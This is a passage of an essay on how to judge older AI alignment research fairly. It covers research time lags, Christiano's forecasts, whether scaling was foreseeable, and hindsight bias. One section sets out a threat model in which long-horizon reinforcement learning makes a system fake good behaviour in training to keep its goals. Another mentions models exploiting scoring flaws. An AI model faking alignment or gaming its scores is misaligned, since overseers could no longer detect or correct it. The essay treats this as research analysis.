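Sherwin and Isenson, who ran the project, knew its question was narrow. They wrote that their results did not cast doubt on the value of undirected science over 50 years or more. They thought such science reached engineers mostly as established theory, through textbooks, handbooks and university courses. This weakens one defence of the 20-year limit, that the teams found fewer events towards the start of the period and so probably missed little. The teams may have missed few direct contributions from engineering but still missed most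 of what came through textbooks.

The final report also estimated how long research took to reach a military system: about nine years for basic research on a particular problem, and 20 years or more for some undirected research. The true delays were probably longer on average, because the teams could not count research that took longer than the period they studied. By these figures, a first verdict on the usefulness of alignment theory from 2014 would be due between 2023 and the mid-2030s. Weapons of the 1950s are a weak guide to AI, which changes faster, but the delays are a reason to distrust a final verdict reached as soon as a rival method succeeds.

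Both studies started from successes and worked backwards, so neither could show how often each kind of research produced nothing useful. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering defended this choice by arguing that failure is very hard to define. Its example was the Navaho missile, which never entered service but produced much useful technology. Critics of agent foundations face the same difficulty if the programme never reaches its main goal but other people use some of its ideas.

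Project Hindsight also found useful research that had at first looked unpromising. In at least four cases, an idea that later became a dominant technology had first lost out to a more popular proposal, and its originator had to find money elsewhere. According to the final report, a reasonable test of cost-effectiveness at the time would probably have stopped all four. The funders who refused may have judged the evidence correctly. The report recommended keeping several sources of funding for every field, so that one sensible refusal would not end a line of work.

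### The changing verdict on long-horizon reinforcement learning

Verdicts in AI can change much faster. Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error, making it more likely to repeat what scored well. The horizon is how much the system does before it is scored. It is short when the system is scored on one chatbot reply, and would be very long if the system were scored on a year of running a company.

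In 2018 and 2019, Christiano expected advanced AI to look more like AlphaZero and AlphaStar, DeepMind's systems for board games and the video game StarCraft II, with reinforcement learning using the large majority of the computing power. He worried that training over long horizons would make AI much more capable and also harder to align. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, he said he had been wrong about how much such training would matter. Language models had come a long way by imitating human writing, with only a little reinforcement learning afterwards. But he was still afraid of reinforcement learning and thought it could easily become more important.

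Anyone judging his expectation in 2023 would have considered it a mistake, as he did himself. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, which was trained with reinforcement learning, and other developers soon trained their own reasoning models. These models were much better at mathematics and programming. On capability, his original expectation now looks better than it did when he gave it up.

Whether training a reasoning model counts as long-horizon depends on the definition. In his 2018 forecasts, Christiano treated training as short-horizon if it covered fewer than 5,000 words and the score came from people or an easily obtained substitute, not from long-term results. A reasoning model can exceed that length before it answers a mathematics problem, but the answer can be checked quickly and easily, so the model can be trained without waiting for long-term results in the outside world.

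AI agents, which act by running programs or using websites, could bring training closer to long-term results. An Anthropic researcher discussed how close it had come by late 2025 in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. In early 2024 the same researcher had put the chance of a catastrophic problem from long-horizon reinforcement learning at 20–25%, higher than for either of the other two causes considered. The argument has several steps:

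1. Companies will want AI that can pursue goals in the world over long periods, such as an AI chief executive.
2. Money and influence help with almost any such goal, so the training will reward systems that seek them.
3. With enough of this training, a system is likely to develop stable long-term goals of its own.
4. Most systems with such goals would have a reason to behave well during training, so that nobody changes those goals.
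5. Once a system behaves well for that reason, its scores no longer reveal bad goals, and training on those scores does not correct them.

Almost two years later, the researcher still considered this the most worrying threat, but wrote that developers had hardly encountered it yet and were doing little training on long-term goals in the real world. They had encountered a milder problem, in which models learned to exploit flaws in the scoring and then misbehaved more widely, but people could still detect this easily.

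By late 2025, Christiano's concession needed revision on capability and, to some extent, on alignment. It still held for long-term training in the real world, if the Anthropic researcher was right. That is one insider's judgment, and it may now be outdated, since the researcher also thought training was clearly moving towards such tasks. The researcher's example was Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business. Someone judging the concession in late 2026 would need newer evidence about how developers train their agents.

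### When it is too early to tell

Much alignment research is meant for AI systems that may not exist yet. The Anthropic researcher wrote in late 2025 that people could still read through what models were doing and understand it, sometimes with help from another model. Methods for supervising AI whose actions are too complex for people to understand had therefore not yet been used on the problem they were designed for. Any verdict on their usefulness is provisional, including the favourable verdict on learning from human feedback as a first step towards them.

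A judge can still settle some claims before those systems arrive. In early 2024 the Anthropic researcher gave a 5–10% chance that training ever larger models to predict text would by itself cause catastrophic misalignment. By late 2025 the researcher had lowered the estimate to 1–5%, because much larger models still behaved like predictors and had not become agents with their own goals.

But "too early to tell" can also protect a research programme from being judged indefinitely. Some critics complain that the central ideas of alignment theory make no testable predictions until AI is becoming dangerously powerful. If a prediction failed then, it would be too late to help anyone choose better research.

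People can also redefine the problem once part of it looks solved. To illustrate how hard it is to specify goals, two alignment researchers in 2019 described a household robot that does its chores but causes damage nobody thought to forbid. A critic later predicted that if someone built a robot that cleaned well and broke nothing, many people in the field would say this had never been the hard part. Some could fairly say so, since at least one researcher had warned in the same period that a method might stop robots from breaking vases and still fail for a far more intelligent system. The reply is less convincing from someone who had treated the robot as a serious example and changed the standard only after the problem became easier.

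Researchers can guard against this by stating, before the work starts, what result would count as failure and by what date. A group studying how AI systems form goals might write in January 2027 that it will consider its approach a failure if, by the end of 2030, it has not correctly predicted any behaviour of a trained system that the developers did not expect. If the theory applies only to systems that do not exist yet, the group can tie the deadline to their arrival, for example two years after an AI first runs a real business without supervision. It should also set a final calendar date, because otherwise the deadline may never come.

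Nobody can apply this rule to 2014 now, but a judge of older work can look for statements the researchers made at the time about what would change their minds. If there are none, the judge can at least base an end date on how long similar research usually takes, and choose it before checking which date would make the programme look best or worst. The verdict on usefulness should then include its date, as in "not useful to developers by 2026". If a programme misses a fair deadline, its supporters need a new argument for continuing it.

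## Rebuilding what could be known before large language models

A fair judgment of a research bet depends on what people could have known when they made it, and memory is unreliable evidence of that. Students in the Nixon study misremembered their own forecasts within months. Someone judging alignment research has to go back about ten years and usually needs to know what other people believed, so most of the evidence has to come from documents written at the time.

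### Building a dated evidence file

The judge first collects documents from before the decision date and sets aside everything later. An author can edit a web page without changing the date at the top, so the judge should look for an archived copy if the exact wording matters.

Some documents are better evidence than others of what a person believed. A rough order, from best to worst, is:

1. Forecasts with numbers. Someone who wrote down a 20% chance of an event by 2030 cannot easily claim later to have meant something else.
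2. Private memos released later. The writer had no public to please, but whoever releases old memos can choose the ones that have aged well.
3. Papers. They have fixed wording and clear dates, but researchers write them partly to satisfy reviewers.
4. Blog posts and forum comments. People are often franker there, but also vaguer, and they can change the text afterwards.
5. Later recollections. These suffer from the very memory errors that the judge is trying to avoid, and are most useful when they lead to an older document.

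The ranking of sources can change with the question. For example, a paper is the best evidence of what results researchers had, but it may be poor evidence of why they wanted them. The ranking also covers only what people believed, not how carefully they reasoned, since even a precise forecast can be careless.

Next, the judge lists the alternatives that people were seriously considering, including the ones that failed. In 2016, someone who wanted to build general AI could train agents by trial and error in games and simulated worlds, combine neural networks with explicit logic, copy more of the brain's structure, or look for algorithms that learn from less data. Training a network to predict text was another option. If the judge leaves out the others, the choice looks much easier than it was.

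The judge also marks which documents were public. Amodei's unreleased argument from around 2018 is relevant to judging Amodei, or colleagues who read it, but not an outside funder. A public document may have had few readers, so the judge must also decide what a competent person in the same position would have come across. A full-time grant-maker in AI should have read more than a student.

### Was scaling foreseeable?

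Many complaints about older alignment research assume that researchers should have anticipated the scaling hypothesis, the claim that making neural networks and their training larger is enough, or nearly enough, for general AI.

Until about 2018 or 2019, the alignment researcher Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel did not take seriously the possibility of general AI in his lifetime. He calls this an error, because the evidence already supported a chance of more than 10% within 50 years. But he doesn't think he should have known how it would happen. In his view, training on huge amounts of internet text turned out to be almost all that was needed, and the evidence available beforehand could not have settled this. He argues that even in 2018, an impartial observer should have become only moderately more confident in scaling.

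His example is some early research by the Chinese company Baidu. In December 2017 its researchers reported that a neural network's error falls predictably as its training data grows, in language modelling, translation and several other tasks. The pattern is roughly a power law:

error = a × D^(−b),

where D is the amount of data, and a and b are constants that researchers measure for each task. If b is 0.07, ten times as much data multiplies the error by 10^(−0.07), or about 0.85, which is a cut of 15%. A curve like this is a good reason to expect that larger training runs will produce better predictions of text. It is a much weaker reason to expect that a model with slightly better predictions will be able to write a program or prove a theorem.

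Suppose an observer gave the scaling hypothesis a 10% chance before reading the Baidu paper, and thought the paper's results were twice as likely if the hypothesis was true as if it was false. The observer's odds would rise from 1:9 to 2:9, a probability of about 18%. To pass 50%, the observer would have to think the results were more than nine times as likely if the hypothesis was true. A ratio that high is hard to defend, because people who doubted that scaling would lead to general AI could also expect smooth improvement on narrow tasks. A critic who thinks scaling was obvious by 2018 needs to explain why the ratio should be much higher than two, or point to other evidence.

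One person replied to Gietelink Oldenziel that they would have put about 20% on the scaling hypothesis in 2016. They defined it as the claim that people could reach general AI by scaling up deep learning or deep reinforcement learning, without major new algorithms. They still expected general AI to arrive after 2035, because they thought it might need far more computing power than anyone could soon afford.

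This is a recollection, so the figure of 20% may be too high. In Fischhoff's experiments, learning an ending roughly doubled the odds that people gave it. If the same thing happened here, the original odds were 1 to 8, or about 11%, rather than 1 to 4. This correction is rough, because those students were judging a story, not remembering a forecast. The commenter also fitted a later estimate to an earlier, vaguer belief. They illustrated the amount of computing power they had expected with a figure from a well-known 2020 report, while admitting that they had not thought about it very explicitly in 2016.

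The commenter also remembered strong social pressure from academic colleagues against assigning even a 20% probability to scaling, and against taking general AI seriously. If others felt the same pressure, the public documents of 2016 make the field look more sceptical than it was.

Surveys are useful here because researchers can answer them without their colleagues knowing. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers of 352 respondents gave a 50% chance within 45 years and a 10% chance within nine. In Toby Walsh's survey of early 2017, AI experts gave a similar date, around 2061. Gietelink Oldenziel's claim that academics almost universally ridiculed or ignored the possibility of general AI within a lifetime is therefore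 not quite right. Many may have kept quiet about a view that they were willing to give in a survey. However, only about a fifth of those invited to the 2016 survey took part, and people interested in the subject may have been more likely to answer.

These figures also depend on how the question was framed. When Grace and colleagues asked about the automation of all human jobs, which is nearly the same event, the date for a 50% chance moved to about 120 years away. The survey questions were also mostly about when AI would reach certain abilities, not which method would get it there. Respondents in 2016 expected AI to write good high-school essays by about 2026, but ChatGPT could do so several years earlier. This suggests that they underestimated progress in language, but an earlier forecast would not have shown that they expected scaling to produce it.

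Leading laboratories showed what they believed by how they spent their money. DeepMind was building its virtual world for agents. Gietelink Oldenziel points out that OpenAI had mainly expected progress from reinforcement learning in varied environments, and was not convinced about training on text until its early GPT models showed promise. In June 2018, OpenAI presented both the first GPT model and OpenAI Five, a team of agents that learned to play the video game Dota 2. A reader of both announcements could reasonably have thought that OpenAI Five was the bigger advance.

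Rohin Shah, then a PhD student working on alignment at the University of California, Berkeley, found OpenAI Five extremely surprising because he had not expected such simple methods to master so complicated a game. When he joined the field in late 2017, he expected ordinary deep learning to generalise too poorly to lead to general AI. He spent months working out what the result meant, and was still writing sceptically about deep learning in December 2018. Evidence for scaling was therefore changing the minds of attentive researchers in 2018, but the evidence that most impressed Shah did not involve language.

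Before deep learning took off, some people at MIRI thought that more computing power without deep new insights into intelligence was less likely to be the key to general AI. A member of the institute has since acknowledged that events proved this wrong. The same member says that by 2016 or 2017 various people there had changed their minds about timing and put the median date for general AI between 2030 and 2040.

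The main items in an evidence file on scaling might look like this:

| Date | Evidence | Kind of evidence | Could outsiders see it then? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980s onwards | Hans Moravec's forecasts from growth in computing power | Dated forecast | Yes |
| About 2008 | Shane Legg's median date of 2028 for general AI | Dated forecast | Yes |
| 2016 | Survey of 352 machine-learning researchers | Forecasts with numbers | Yes, from 2017 |
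| 2016 | One person's 20% for scaling | Recollection | No |
| December 2017 | Baidu's results on training data | Paper | Yes |
| About 2018 | Amodei's argument for rapid progress | Private document, which Ngo recalls | No |
| 2019 | Leike's estimate of about six years | Recollection | No |

On this evidence, a careful outsider could have given scaling roughly a 10–20% chance in 2016 and somewhat more by the end of 2018. That is grounds for criticizing a funder who ignored scaling completely, but not one who mainly backed other approaches. Decisions made after mid-2020 should be judged differently, because by then GPT-3 was public and OpenAI researchers had published detailed scaling laws for language models.

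### The forecasters who were right

The forecasts of Moravec, a roboticist, and Legg, a founder of DeepMind, count against the view that scaling was hard to foresee. Gietelink Oldenziel credits both with giving fairly precise dates decades ahead, and for the right reasons. Moravec, for example, saw very early how much would depend on computing power. Unlike the futurist Ray Kurzweil, neither made many other forecasts that failed.

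But people now remember Moravec and Legg because events matched their forecasts. Gietelink Oldenziel thinks that for each of them there were dozens of forecasters who were wrong, and that even if he had known about their views, he should have given them only slightly more credence.

An invented example shows why. Suppose 1,000 people forecast how and when general AI will arrive. Fifty have real insight, and 25 of them turn out to be right. The other 950 each have a 5% chance of being right by luck, so about 48 of them are right too. Only 25 of the 73 correct forecasters, or about a third, have real insight. Before the outcome is known, a forecaster chosen at random has a 5% chance of having it.

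Good reasons and few failures should raise those chances for Moravec and Legg, and they deserve credit for what they saw. But people who didn't believe them weren't necessarily at fault, because in 2008 other forecasters also had detailed arguments and hadn't yet been proved wrong.

To avoid this selection problem, a judge can choose forecasts by a rule that doesn't depend on the outcome. The judge might take every forecast about general AI from one conference, or every reply to one survey, and count the failures along with the successes. Searching for "early predictions of scaling" mostly turns up people who were right.

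Gietelink Oldenziel's own account shows that people can misremember even who made a forecast. He originally named Jan Leike alongside Moravec, and a commenter agreed that the two had been the most accurate. When someone else mentioned Legg's early predictions, Gietelink Oldenziel realised that he had confused Leike with Legg and corrected the name. Without the correction, Leike might have become known for a forecast he never made.

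### The dispute over what researchers thought in 2019

People also disagree about what older alignment research was trying to solve. *How do you feel about LessWrong these days?* (Bird Concept, 2023) asked users of LessWrong, an online forum where alignment is often discussed, for their opinions of the site. The thread opened on 5 December, a year after the release of ChatGPT. In it, Matthew Barnett, who researches AI progress, argued that some people in the field were rewriting their history.

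Barnett became heavily involved in LessWrong's alignment discussions in 2019. He remembered people having fairly firm views about the problem, which implied predictions about AI well before superintelligence. He thought that by 2023 people often forgot those assumptions, or even played them down to make the field's record look better.

His main example was the household robot, from a blog post that Shah and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov published in February 2019. They explained that people easily leave an unbroken vase out of the robot's reward because they are so used to having such preferences satisfied. They also said they were not discussing how systems fail in unfamiliar conditions, which is a separate problem.

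Barnett predicted that many people would shrug off a robot that did its chores without causing damage. He thought anyone who took the 2019 post at face value should instead say that a substantial part of the problem had been solved. GPT-4 already seemed to him strong evidence of the same kind, because it mostly did what people meant, not just what they literally asked for.

Barnett asked why it was so hard to find anyone who had predicted, before language models, that these problems would be trivial for systems at or below human level. He did not accept that people had merely disagreed with Shah in private, and he wanted to see where they had written down any disagreement.

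One commenter cited the warning mentioned above, by alignment researcher Abram Demski, about methods that protect vases but fail for far more intelligent systems. Barnett considered this weak evidence because Demski had not predicted that the household problem would be easy.

A member of MIRI cited *The Value Learning Problem*, a core paper from the institute's first research agenda. According to its abstract, a machine that understood its designers' intentions would not necessarily act on them. Barnett replied that the paper had allowed for machines that understand people, but his point was that GPT-4 also usually acted on what people wanted. He could not find a claim in the paper that this would be easy to achieve.

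Barnett was therefore asking for a combined prediction that ordinary methods would make roughly human-level systems behave well but would fail for superintelligence. Many people had predicted the failure for superintelligence, but he remembered far fewer predicting that the methods would work for human-level systems.

Another participant asked why people who had never expressed a view on human-level systems should now change their minds. Barnett answered that if developers can align systems near human level, they can use those systems to help align more capable ones. He added that a method that works further than expected is probably better than people thought, even if it fails eventually. These are reasons to revise a forecast today, but they don't show that someone misdescribed what they believed in 2019.

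One defender of MIRI's older arguments conceded that he had assumed intelligence and agency, the capacity to pursue goals, were much more closely connected than they turned out to be. He had also expected AI to start planning towards goals before it understood its own situation. He said the actual order surprised him, but he still expected the old problems to appear once developers built systems with enough agency.

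#### Christiano's archive and forecasts

Christiano replied by pointing to his public writing from 2014 to 2020, in which he had repeatedly said that long before AI became catastrophically dangerous, it would be good at predicting which behaviour people would rate highly. He worried more about systems whose proposals were too clever for people to understand, and about systems that behaved well only until they had a chance to misbehave. He also pointed to a 2015 post in which he had expected agents based on language models to work well.

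Christiano also said that by 2017 he expected learning from human feedback to work pretty well with language models, but he was less able to prove this. He said the expectation had influenced his choice of research and his discussions inside OpenAI, though he acknowledged that it was not clear from his public writing. Papers from 2019 onwards that applied the method to language models fit his account. But outsiders in 2017 could not have known what he expected, so his expectation is relevant to judging him and his colleagues rather than the rest of the field.

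His strongest evidence was a set of forecasts he had made and shared in autumn 2018. They concerned transformative AI, which usually means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. He gave a 7.5% chance that developers would reach it by 2028 with reinforcement learning over short tasks. He gave another 7.5% chance that such training could produce clever enough models by 2028, but engineering problems would delay transformative AI by a further five to ten years.

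Since these outcomes exclude each other, Christiano gave a total of 15% to short-horizon training producing sufficiently capable models by 2028. He thought this was probably higher than almost anyone else in machine learning would have said, though he had no figures from them to compare. If another forecaster had said 3%, Christiano's probability would be five times as high, and the event happening would be substantial evidence in his favour. If it didn't happen, the evidence against him would be weak, because he had given that outcome 85% and the other forecaster 97%. A forecaster can therefore earn credit for giving an event 15%, even though he didn't predict that it would happen.

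Christiano also listed his mistakes. Besides overrating long-horizon reinforcement learning, he had expected developers to gain more by dividing tasks among many copies of a model. Letting a single model reason step by step worked well for longer than he had expected. He thought his opinions from 2012 to 2014 were much worse than his later ones. He warned that his reading of his own archive was probably very biased, and invited people to find passages that counted against him.

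Barnett accepted that Christiano's past views looked better than most and that his own description of alignment researchers had been too broad. He added that more pessimistic views had circulated much more widely on LessWrong, where most of his discussions on the subject had taken place.

#### Shah's admission and warning

Shah, one of the people whose posts Barnett had used, replied. He was the researcher mentioned earlier who had at first seen alignment as constructing the right goal for an AI system. He wrote of this framing, "In hindsight this was clearly wrong." A major difficulty had seemed to be that a small error in the goal could ruin the result, and he suspected that he had still considered such errors a significant problem until about mid-2019.

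Going by his own dates, Shah probably still took the problem seriously when he published the post in February 2019, which supports Barnett's reading of it. To his credit, Shah admitted the error and described his old views as less consistent than his summary made them sound.

Some of his account can be checked against AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, an interview from 6 August 2019. In it, he gave a very rough 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without extra effort from those most concerned about the long-term future. This was before GPT-3 and ChatGPT, so he was already optimistic before language models turned out to be fairly cooperative.

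Shah also advised against relying too heavily on blog posts written for machine-learning researchers or papers written for their conferences. In *How do you feel about LessWrong these days?*, the thread where Barnett had made his complaint, Shah confirmed that he had written the robot post for that audience. He said authors often could not give their real reasons for doing the work because reviewers would object. He had heard second-hand of a reviewer who found a paper technically solid but wanted to reject it because it was motivated by the safety of general AI, which the reviewer did not believe in.

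A paper may be written to satisfy reviewers and hide the researchers' real motives. That is a good reason to be careful with papers, but it doesn't excuse any particular one. A judge who suspects a hidden motive should look for a grant application, an internal memo or a post for other alignment researchers from the same period. Without one, the only evidence for the motive is memory. Researchers also can't dismiss one paper as written for reviewers because it looks mistaken, then cite another as proof of foresight because it looks wise.

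#### The argument continues over Bostrom

Barnett had also made his case in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, an essay that draws on older MIRI texts. He noted that an AI that merely understands human values may be of little help in identifying them, since it could lie or stay silent. The main difficulty Yudkowsky foresaw in identifying human values was that they are complex.

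People kept telling Matthew Barnett that the hard part had always been getting AI to care about human values, not to understand them. In *All of Matthew Barnett's Comments + Replies*, he answers a request for citations by quoting *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the risks of advanced AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who had disagreed with Barnett, changed his mind after reading the quotation. He had thought Bostrom probably had no particular opinion about whether understanding would arrive before agency. He now thought Bostrom had expected them to develop together, so models with understanding but little agency should have been a welcome surprise.

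Kokotajlo had also cited the book to support his own position, pointing to Bostrom's prediction that AI would seem safer as it became smarter, until it was smart enough to turn on people. Barnett objected that the prediction could explain the good behaviour of current models only if they were pretending. When Kokotajlo reread the passage, he agreed that pretence was Bostrom's central example, but found that Bostrom had also allowed for an AI that sincerely helps people until it passes some threshold of intelligence.

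Barnett's narrower claim holds up fairly well in this dispute. Some prominent researchers did treat the household problem as serious, and the participants found few clear predictions that it would be easy up to human level. His evidence doesn't show that researchers in general later changed their account of what they had believed. To show that about anyone, he would need a statement the person made before language models and a conflicting description of it that the same person gave afterwards.

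### Mistakes in reading old documents

A large enough archive contains a line to support almost any verdict. Christiano's writing includes both a prescient post about language-model agents and mistaken expectations about reinforcement learning, so quoting only one would give a false impression. It helps to copy the whole passage into the file, then search the author's other work from the same year for the strongest evidence against the critic's reading. Kokotajlo learned something about Bostrom by copying out the whole passage, even though he already knew the book.

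Words also change their meaning. Shah still broadly agreed with what he had said in August 2019, but noted that he had used "mesa optimizer" differently from how people used it in 2023. The term now usually refers to a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal. Similarly, the person who remembered giving "scaling" 20% in 2016 had included deep reinforcement learning in the term. Reading that as a 20% forecast for large language models would credit them with a more specific claim than they had made.

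The same difficulty affects arguments about who had an idea first. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, complained that people claimed to have known all along that an AI trained with rewards need not come to want rewards. Barnett sympathised with his complaint about people revising history, but thought others had made this point by 2019 and cited his own post from that December. Whether that post contains the same idea depends on how a reader would have understood it at the time, which is easier to judge before rereading Turner's version.

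Alignment researchers disagreed with one another, though critics often write about "the field" or "LessWrong" as though everyone in it had held one opinion. Most people in Shah's laboratory worked on learning human values, but a colleague there recalled not being very excited about that work and caring more about what goals a system might develop during training. In the comments on *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, someone questioned the description of Shah's 90% as unusually high, since nobody had given evidence of what other safety researchers believed. The commenter worried that newcomers would adopt a pessimistic view because they thought all the respected people already held it.

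An evidence file should give a named person and a date for each belief. A survey is the best evidence of what the field believed, and the views of a few famous authors are a poor substitute.

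## How much the outcome should count

Two careful people can read the same documents from 2016 and disagree about whether they justified a 5% or a 35% credence in the scaling hypothesis. Both also know how well large language models later did. Some philosophers argue that this success is evidence about which reading is right. If so, a fair judge should give the outcome some weight rather than ignore it, and needs a way to work out how much.

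### Why an event can be evidence about the past

The philosopher Brian Hedden, in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* (2019), gives two separate arguments that people are often right to rate the old evidence for an event as stronger once they learn that the event happened.

One reason to count the outcome is that a judge seldom knows everything the decider knew. Suppose a juror has to decide whether a railway company should have foreseen a derailment. The juror reads a short summary of the facts, but people who had worked on the line for years had seen far more than the summary includes. Evidence points towards the truth more often than away from it, so the derailment makes it more likely that those workers had seen signs of danger. Hedden allows for exceptions. If a demon had been planting misleading evidence, the derailment would suggest that the line had looked safe.

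His other reason applies even when the judge has all the evidence, because people can be unsure what a body of evidence supports. In Hedden's example, someone has raw data on a chemical and a rare cancer and wants to run a regression, a standard method for estimating how one thing depends on another, but has forgotten how to write one step of the formula. One version gives an exposed person a 0.999 probability of getting the cancer, and the other gives 0.001. They have no idea which is right, so they settle on 0.5. Then they learn that an exposed person did get the cancer. This was 999 times as likely if the first version is correct, so they should now be almost certain that the data had supported 0.999 all along.

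Hedden thinks ordinary scientific judgment involves similar doubts, though few research questions come down to one forgotten formula. People have to weigh a hypothesis's simplicity against how well it fits the data, and nobody knows exactly how much weight each deserves. In 2016 the scaling hypothesis was very simple, but many of its rivals better explained what neural networks still could not do. The later success of scaling is some evidence that people should have given simplicity more weight.

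Hedden and Dorst (2021), in *(Almost) All Evidence is Higher-Order Evidence*, explain the logic with a coin that may be biased towards heads. Learning that the coin is biased should make a person expect heads more strongly, so by the rules of probability, seeing heads should make the person more confident that it is biased. Likewise, if learning that the old evidence strongly supported an event would make a judge expect the event more strongly, then learning that the event happened should make the judge more confident that the evidence had strongly supported it.

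The argument assumes that people can reasonably be unsure what their evidence supports, and that well-supported claims are true more often than poorly supported ones. Some philosophers reject the second assumption in the form that the argument needs. They hold that a person's opinion about the strength of the evidence usually has no bearing on what that person should believe about the event itself. In *Rationality in Hindsight* (undated), Aaron Bronfman answers a similar view with the example of a drug that ruins people's reasoning about flowers without their noticing. Someone who concludes that the flowers will bloom, and then learns that they had taken the drug, should become less confident, even though they have learned nothing new about the flowers.

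Bronfman also considers the complaint that it is unfair to criticize forecasters using facts they could not have known. It would be unfair to require them to have known the result. But a judge can require only that they reasoned well from the evidence of the time, and use the result as a clue to whether they did. Bronfman concludes only that, in many cases, a prediction's failure is some evidence that it was not rational.

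A different objection is that a perfect reasoner would always know what the evidence supported, and so would learn nothing about it from the outcome. Hedden doubts this, but points out that even if it were true, it would matter little for people, because nobody reasons perfectly. Someone who is unsure how to read the evidence should use whatever helps, including the outcome.

Hedden calls his defence partial because people may shift their view further than the outcome justifies, or shift it to protect their self-esteem. He also warns that if hindsight often improves people's judgment of old evidence, trying to remove its influence could make that judgment worse.

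### What the experiments can rule out

Mikkel Gerken replies to Hedden in *Assessing the evidence for outcome bias and hindsight bias* (2024). He restates Hedden's main insights as two principles and argues that psychologists often recognize them, use them in their explanations and design studies around them. He concludes that there is still ample evidence for both biases.

The bypass experiments support him on outcome bias. Students rated decisions lower after a bad result even when Baron and Hershey had given them the odds and made clear that the decision-maker knew nothing more.

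The hindsight experiments are harder to interpret, because they usually give people a story without probabilities. Students who read about the Gurkha war could reasonably be unsure how strongly the account pointed to a British victory. They also didn't know that some of the endings were false, so part of the shift in their estimates toward the ending they were given may have been sensible.

In *Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias*, Kneer and Skoczen tried to show that shifts in judgment caused by knowing the outcome are a bias, instead of assuming it. They ran ten experiments with 2,043 participants. In the first, a strawberry farmer houses her workers near a river that flooded two years earlier. This year she spends money on the workers' kitchens instead of flood protection. In one version the river stays low, and in the other a flood kills a worker and his two children. People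 who read about the deaths thought a flood had been more likely than people who read that the river stayed low (d = 0.66).

This effect was much smaller when the same people judged both versions and could consider whether the outcome ought to matter. Kneer and Skoczen take the difference as a sign that the larger effect is a mistake. But if Hedden is right, we should expect the same pattern. Someone who sees both versions knows that identical evidence came before a flood and before a dry season, which is a reason to discount the outcomes that someone who sees only the flood doesn't have. Comparing the two groups therefore can't show how much of the shift is unreasonable.

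The best evidence of error comes from cases where the judge knows the probabilities, or where learning the outcome changes the judgment more than any reasonable doubt about the evidence could explain.

### Judging one's own past opinion

The philosopher Kevin Dorst has extended the argument to people's memories of their own past opinions. In one example from *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias* (2024), a stranger might guess that Dorst's brother is 60% confident that Dorst likes broccoli. If the stranger then learns that Dorst does like it, the guess should rise, perhaps to 80% or 90%, because brothers tend to know such things.

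Dorst thinks that after an event happens, people who trust their own judgment even slightly should raise their estimate of how strongly they had expected it. Someone who says "75%" about an election may not know whether their real confidence was closer to 70% or 80%. If they trust their judgment, they should think their confidence was probably higher for things that turned out to be true. Dorst proves that a person who updates by the rules of probability will raise their estimate exactly when they expect their earlier credence to be positively correlated with the truth.

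He says the result has limits. People who know exactly what their earlier credence was, for example because they were betting on a fair coin, should not shift at all, and neither should people who have no trust in their earlier judgment. He also doesn't claim that the shifts psychologists measure are the right size, since people may trust themselves too much.

Critics object that someone who forecast 20% had no truer opinion behind that number for later events to reveal, just as students who look up the answers after an exam can't claim to have known them during it. A defender of Dorst can reply that a single number often captures people's attitudes badly, as when someone says 75% but is willing to bet at 80%. In *Finding Error*, the legal scholar Sanchirico (2003) sides with the critics on memory. He considers it irrational to use an outcome to work out what one would have thought without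 it, but often rational to use it to judge what other people knew.

The critics are right about track records, whichever side is right about private opinions. If a researcher wrote down 20% in 2016, the judge should use 20%. If they wrote nothing down but now know the outcome, they may reasonably guess that they had leaned towards it. But nobody should score that guess as a successful forecast, because knowing the outcome influenced it.

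### The size of a justified shift

The arguments so far show that a judge may shift in response to the outcome, and a short calculation shows how far. Let P be the probability justified by the old evidence. The judge doesn't know P but has some idea of its possible values. E(P) is the average of those values, weighted by how likely the judge thinks each one is, and Var(P) is their variance, the average squared distance from E(P).

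Assume that the judge trusts the evidence, so that on learning it had supported 35%, the judge would give the event a 35% chance. When the event happens, each possible value of P gains weight in proportion to how strongly it predicted the event. The new average is then E(P²)/E(P). Since Var(P) = E(P²) − E(P)², this can be rewritten as

E(P | event) = E(P) + Var(P)/E(P).

The justified rise is therefore the variance divided by the starting average. It depends on how unsure the judge was about the evidence and is zero for a judge who was certain.

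Take a judge who can't decide whether the evidence of 2016 supported the scaling hypothesis at 5% or at 35%, and thinks the two equally likely. The average is 20%. Both values are 15 percentage points away from it, so the variance is 0.15² = 0.0225. If the judge now treats the hypothesis as having come true, the rise is

0.0225 / 0.20 = 0.1125,

or about 11 points. The judge may move from 20% to about 31%.

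The table shows what other judges with the same starting average could conclude. All the figures are illustrative.

| What the judge thought the evidence might have supported | Average before the outcome | Average after the event happens |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, with no doubt | 20% | 20% |
| 15% or 25%, equally likely | 20% | about 21% |
| 5% or 35%, equally likely | 20% | about 31% |
| 0% (three chances in four) or 80% (one chance in four) | 20% | 80% |

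Only someone who started with an extreme view of the evidence can move from 20% to 80%. The judge in the last row thought that, based on the documents of 2016, scaling was either a strong favourite or had no chance. Few people who have read those documents would agree. Someone who started with a range of 5% to 35% can never go above 35%, however impressive language models become, because that is the most they thought the evidence could have supported.

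The judge's confidence in the higher reading can still change a great deal. Success was seven times as likely at 35% as at 5%, so the chance that 35% was the right reading rises from 50% to 87.5%. This could matter in judging a funder who didn't back scaling but should have at any credence above 25%. The judge would go from being evenly split on whether the funder made a mistake to thinking the funder probably did. The mistake would be understandable, since the judge also found the evidence hard to read.

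When an event does not happen, the average falls by Var(P)/(1 − E(P)). For the same judge, this is 0.0225/0.80, or about 3 points, which lowers the average from 20% to 17%. The fall is smaller than the rise when it does happen because the judge expected a failure on either reading.

In practice, the hardest part of using the formula is finding the starting average, which is the estimate the judge would have made without knowing the outcome. Everyone judging AI research in 2026 knows the outcome. If a judge reads the old documents today and estimates 20%, the success of language models has probably raised that estimate already, and adding another 11 points would count the same success twice. The calculation is safer to use as an upper limit. A judge who feels that scaling was 80% likely in 2016 can ask what range of readings would justify that figure, and whether anyone who didn't know the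 outcome would have accepted that range.

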